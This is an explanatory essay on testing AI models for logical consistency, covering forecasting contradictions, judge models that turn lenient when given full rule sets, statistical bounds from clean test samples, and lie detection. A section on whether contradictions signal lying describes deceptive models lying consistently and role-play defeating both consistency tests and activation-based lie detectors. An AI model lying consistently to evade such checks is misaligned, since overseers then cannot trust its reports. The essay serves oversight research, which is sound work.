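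A third related question can help. The football forecaster gives a team a 50% chance of winning the tournament but a 40% chance of getting through its group. An overseer can also ask it for the chance that the team goes out in the group stage. That chance and the chance of getting through must add up to 100%.

- **If it answers 25%**, only one single change makes all three forecasts consistent, which is to raise the chance of getting through from 40% to 75%.
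- **If it answers 60%**, the only single change that works is to lower the chance of winning to 40% or less.
- **If it answers 55%**, no single change works, so at least two of the three answers are wrong.

The last result is a proof, but the first two are only evidence. "Getting through" and "going out" are almost the same question, so one misunderstanding about the group could affect both answers. A less closely related question, such as how many points the team will win in its group, would be a more independent check.

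The overseer can also work out the minimum size of the error. In an example from *Dutch Books for Language Models*, a model forecasts a stock's return in standard deviations. It gives 40.00% for a return between −1 and 0, 38.33% for one between 0 and 1, and 81.67% for one between −1 and 1. The first two add up to 78.33%, which is 3.34 percentage points less than the third. Spreading the correction evenly changes each forecast by 1.11 points, so one or more of them must be off by at least that much. The same calculation works for any set of related events, and adding a question can raise this minimum but never lower it.

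When a model contradicts itself, its record on similar questions sometimes shows which answer to trust. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of plain questions correctly but was consistent across reformulations, such as double negatives, only 60.3% of the time. Even if every wrong plain answer (1.1% of cases) was among the contradictions (39.7%), the plain answer was right in at least about 97% of the contradictions. But an overseer can use this method only if similar questions have an answer key.

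### Cause and consequence

To find the cause of a contradiction, a tester can change one thing at a time. *Dutch Books for Language Models* did this with GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, and 14 related forecasts of a stock's next-day return. Chance explained little of the inconsistency, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs. Asking for all 14 forecasts in one message removed nearly all of it. Adding irrelevant remarks, such as that the user's phone battery was at 70%, increased it. The model could therefore produce a consistent set of forecasts, but its separate answers depended too much on the rest of the message.

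Whether an error matters depends on where it occurs. Leela could lose a real game through its bad rook move, but it may never lose one by misjudging a board of randomly placed pieces.

Contradictions can matter a great deal in judge models, which developers use to check other models' replies against written rules. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on a simplified version of 57 rules from OpenAI's Model Spec. A reply that breaks any one rule breaks the set. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that a reply about giving melatonin to a 10-year-old broke the rule against regulated advice when given that rule alone, but found no violation when given the full set. Across 500 scenarios, the judges contradicted themselves in roughly 10% to 30% of cases with two rules and 40% to 80% with all 57.

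Almost all of these judges' shifts were towards leniency, so a developer who shows a judge the full set of rules may miss behaviour that the judge would flag if shown a single rule. But the lenient verdict may sometimes be right, because a judge model may have good reason to read each rule in light of the others, as lawyers do with the clauses of a statute.

### What a clean random sample rules out

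Suppose a tester runs n random, valid tests and finds no violation. If the true yield is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact numbers: 29 clean trials bound the rate below 10%, 299 below 1% and 2,995 below 0.1%. Short clean records prove very little. For example, ten clean trials can't rule out a failure rate of 25.9%, according to *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), which uses the formula to decide when an AI agent may act without approval.

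If a search tests 3,000 question tuples and finds no violations, the true violation rate could still be anywhere from zero to about 0.1%. At 0.1%, a model that answers a million such tuples would contradict itself about 1,000 times.

The same formula applies to checks on the tests themselves. For each of three rules, Yuan and colleagues read 50 groups of related questions that a language model had approved, and found no mistakes. The formula gives an upper bound of 5.8% on the share of bad groups for each rule. If violations are rare, a share within that bound could still produce more false alarms than real violations.

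A failed search bounds the violation rate only for the rule that the tester checked. On 400,000 positions from master games, Fluri and colleagues found no gap above 0.75 when they swapped the two players' positions, which puts an upper bound of about 1 in 130,000 on how often that test finds such a gap. On the same positions, tests of the recommended-move rule found gaps that large about once in 10,000 tries.

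It also covers only the kind of input the tester sampled. Finding no violations in a sample of tidy forecasting questions would reveal little about how the model handles messages in which users mention their mood or phone battery.

### Why a failed adversarial search gives no bound

The 3/n formula assumes that the tests are independent and drawn from the same distribution as real use. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that fuzzers that ignore feedback produce independent tests, while a search bases later tests on earlier results. If a search runs 3,000 variations of one question about Canadian politics and finds no violation, that may be little more evidence than a single random test that finds none.

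A failed search is stronger evidence of consistency if the search was likely to find any contradiction that existed. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a serious contradiction. If the search would find such a contradiction 80% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to 17%. If it would find one only 10% of the time, the chance falls to 47%. Overseers can measure the success rate by planting known contradictions in a test model, as Canale recommends for faults in general.

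Statisticians can sometimes correct for the way a search chose its tests. When ecologists look hardest where they have already found animals, for instance, they can use the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which gives less weight to observations that were more likely to enter the sample. Similarly, if a search asks a model about AI ten times as often as users do, each violation on that topic should count a tenth as much.

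*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) also uses known differences between testing and deployment, to compute an upper bound on the chance that the system will fail in a way testers haven't yet seen. The tester can stop when the bound is low enough. The tests can be adaptive, but only if the tester knows how their distribution differs from that of real use. When a language model invents the questions, nobody knows how likely users are to ask them.

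The bias from adaptive testing may shrink over time. *STADS* (2018), which estimates how much a fuzzer has left to discover in an ordinary program, found that the bias was large early in a search and fell as discoveries slowed. For a language model, it is simpler to run a separate random sample alongside the search and calculate the bound from that sample.

### Errors that never produce a contradiction

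The main objection to consistency tests is that a model can be consistently wrong. A forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% satisfies every rule of probability.

Such errors may make up a growing share of the total as models improve. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. It counted an error as self-consistent if 15 more samples all gave the same wrong answer. Larger models made far fewer of the other errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more.

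Tan and colleagues also tested a detector that measures how much a model's repeated answers differ. They scored it by how often it ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, so guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

Repeating a question is the weakest kind of consistency test. A model that always dates a treaty to 1850 may also say that a minister who died in 1845 signed it. Related questions can expose this contradiction even if the model never changes its answer about the date.

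A second model can also help catch self-consistent errors. The larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one. The models in this study date from 2024, and newer ones may share more or fewer mistakes.

### Are contradictions a sign of lying?

A deceptive model could also lie consistently. Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency tests might detect lies, assuming that it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. In an online discussion of the work, Fluri and Paleka said that GPT-4's contradictions almost certainly came from poor knowledge and reasoning, not from hidden goals. They expect contradictions to become rarer and a better signal of lying as models improve.

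To see what this argument requires, suppose that the model lies in 1% of the question tuples a tester checks. This figure and the others in the table are invented.

| Model | Honest tuples with a contradiction | Lying tuples with a contradiction | Share of contradictions that involve lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes many honest mistakes | 10% | 30% | 3% |
| Makes few honest mistakes | 0.1% | 30% | 75% |
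| Makes few honest mistakes and lies more consistently | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3% |
| As in the second row, but 1% of tests are invalid | 1.1% | 31% | 22% |

Fluri and Paleka's argument describes the change from the first row to the second. The argument fails if the abilities that prevent honest mistakes also make lies more consistent, as in the third row. False alarms also weaken it.

The PICON interviews provide some evidence for the third row. Five of eight groups of role-playing models contradicted themselves less often than people describing their real lives. The result shows that a model can tell an invented story with few contradictions, although the models were often evasive, and playing a character isn't the same as trying to deceive someone.

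Asking questions in separate chats makes lying harder, because the model can't see what it said before. This helps less if the model gives nearly the same answer every time, as GPT-OSS-120B did. A lie that affects many other facts is easier to catch, because the model must adjust its answers on all of them.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, has argued that detecting a deceptive model from its behaviour is probably harder than avoiding deception in the first place. On this view, studying models' internals should take some priority over behavioural tests. Fluri and Paleka partly agreed. They said they tested behaviour because it already worked, and would switch to testing internals if that worked better.

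Tests of models' internals have since made progress but aren't reliable enough to settle the matter. *Did you lie?* (2026) asks a model whether it lied in its last message and reads its activations as it answers yes or no. The median balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on lies and on honest replies) was 0.82, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight such detectors on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the detectors failed, especially when they had to tell one character's true statements from its false ones. Role-play can therefore defeat both approaches, so using them together may not close the gap.

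### What happened when developers repaired the failures

If a violation reveals a general weakness, repairing it should improve the model beyond the tested cases. Pei and colleagues added 100 inputs found by DeepXplore to the training data of three digit classifiers, labeled by a majority vote of the networks. Accuracy improved by 1% to 3% more than with the same number of random or adversarial images. The published classifiers were right on at least 98.3% of test images, so they could gain at most 1.7 percentage points. Differences larger than that may mean that this experiment started from weaker versions of the classifiers or that the random or adversarial images reduced accuracy.

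Fluri and colleagues tried to reduce language models' violations by changing their instructions. Having GPT-4 write out the opposite question cut its negation violations but not its violations of other rules. With GPT-3.5-turbo, negation violations fell from 52.6% to 37.1% and Bayes violations from 68.6% to 51.0%, while paraphrase violations rose from 30.8% to 41.3%. The researchers also told the models to restate each question in a standard form before answering. This didn't reduce paraphrase violations, partly because the models didn't restate different wordings of a question in the same way.

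ArbitrageForecaster, the program from *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* that replaces forecasts with a bettor's corrected prices, had a similar limit. One correction may not make forecasts consistent even on the rule the program applies. Suppose a model gives 50%, 60% and 70% for three successive paraphrases of a question. The program combines the first two into about 55% and the last two into about 65%, so the corrected forecasts for the first two wordings still differ by 10 points. Correcting for negation and paraphrase together made forecasts more consistent on both rules, but the researchers found no reliable gain on other rules or in accuracy.

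In November 2026, Yuan and colleagues improved the consistency and accuracy of a model's forecasts. Their forecaster, GPT-5.1 with web search, answered groups of about seven related questions and explained each forecast. They trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to read all the forecasts and explanations in a group and revise the forecasts. The training reward gave roughly equal weight to accuracy, consistency and closeness to the original forecasts. The table shows the changes from GPT-5.1's original forecasts on 1,587 test questions. Partition violations occur when the probabilities of all possible outcomes don't add up to 100%.

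| Method | Forecasting error (Brier score) | Partition violations | Monotonicity violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained reviser | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Reviser trained without a reward for consistency | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Reviser that doesn't see the explanations | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Average of ten forecasts per question | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Smallest correction that removes every violation | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
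| GPT-5.1 told to make the forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The reward for consistency made the forecasts more consistent but no more accurate. Most of the gain in accuracy depended on the explanations, which contain evidence that the probabilities leave out. The last row shows that a forecaster can become perfectly consistent but less accurate. Yuan and colleagues trained and tested the reviser on the same three kinds of rule, so its gains may not carry over to other kinds.

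Liao and colleagues trained a judge, Gemma-4-31B, to make its verdict on the full set of rules match its verdicts on single rules. On new scenarios, its inconsistency fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. The training changed 36.4% of its verdicts on the full set but only 3.7% of those on single rules. The researchers had chosen to bring the full-set verdicts into line with the single-rule ones, and they consider the reverse equally valid. Once a developer trains a model on a consistency rule, passing that rule is weaker evidence of consistency, so an overseer needs other consistency rules that weren't used in the training.

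The fault can also lie in the rules a judge has to apply. Liao and colleagues had one language model agent search for scenarios that the rules left unclear while another rewrote the rules. The two best versions stated which rules take priority and added exceptions. With the same judge, these versions made 17.8% and 21.4% of new scenarios consistent and made 4.0% inconsistent.
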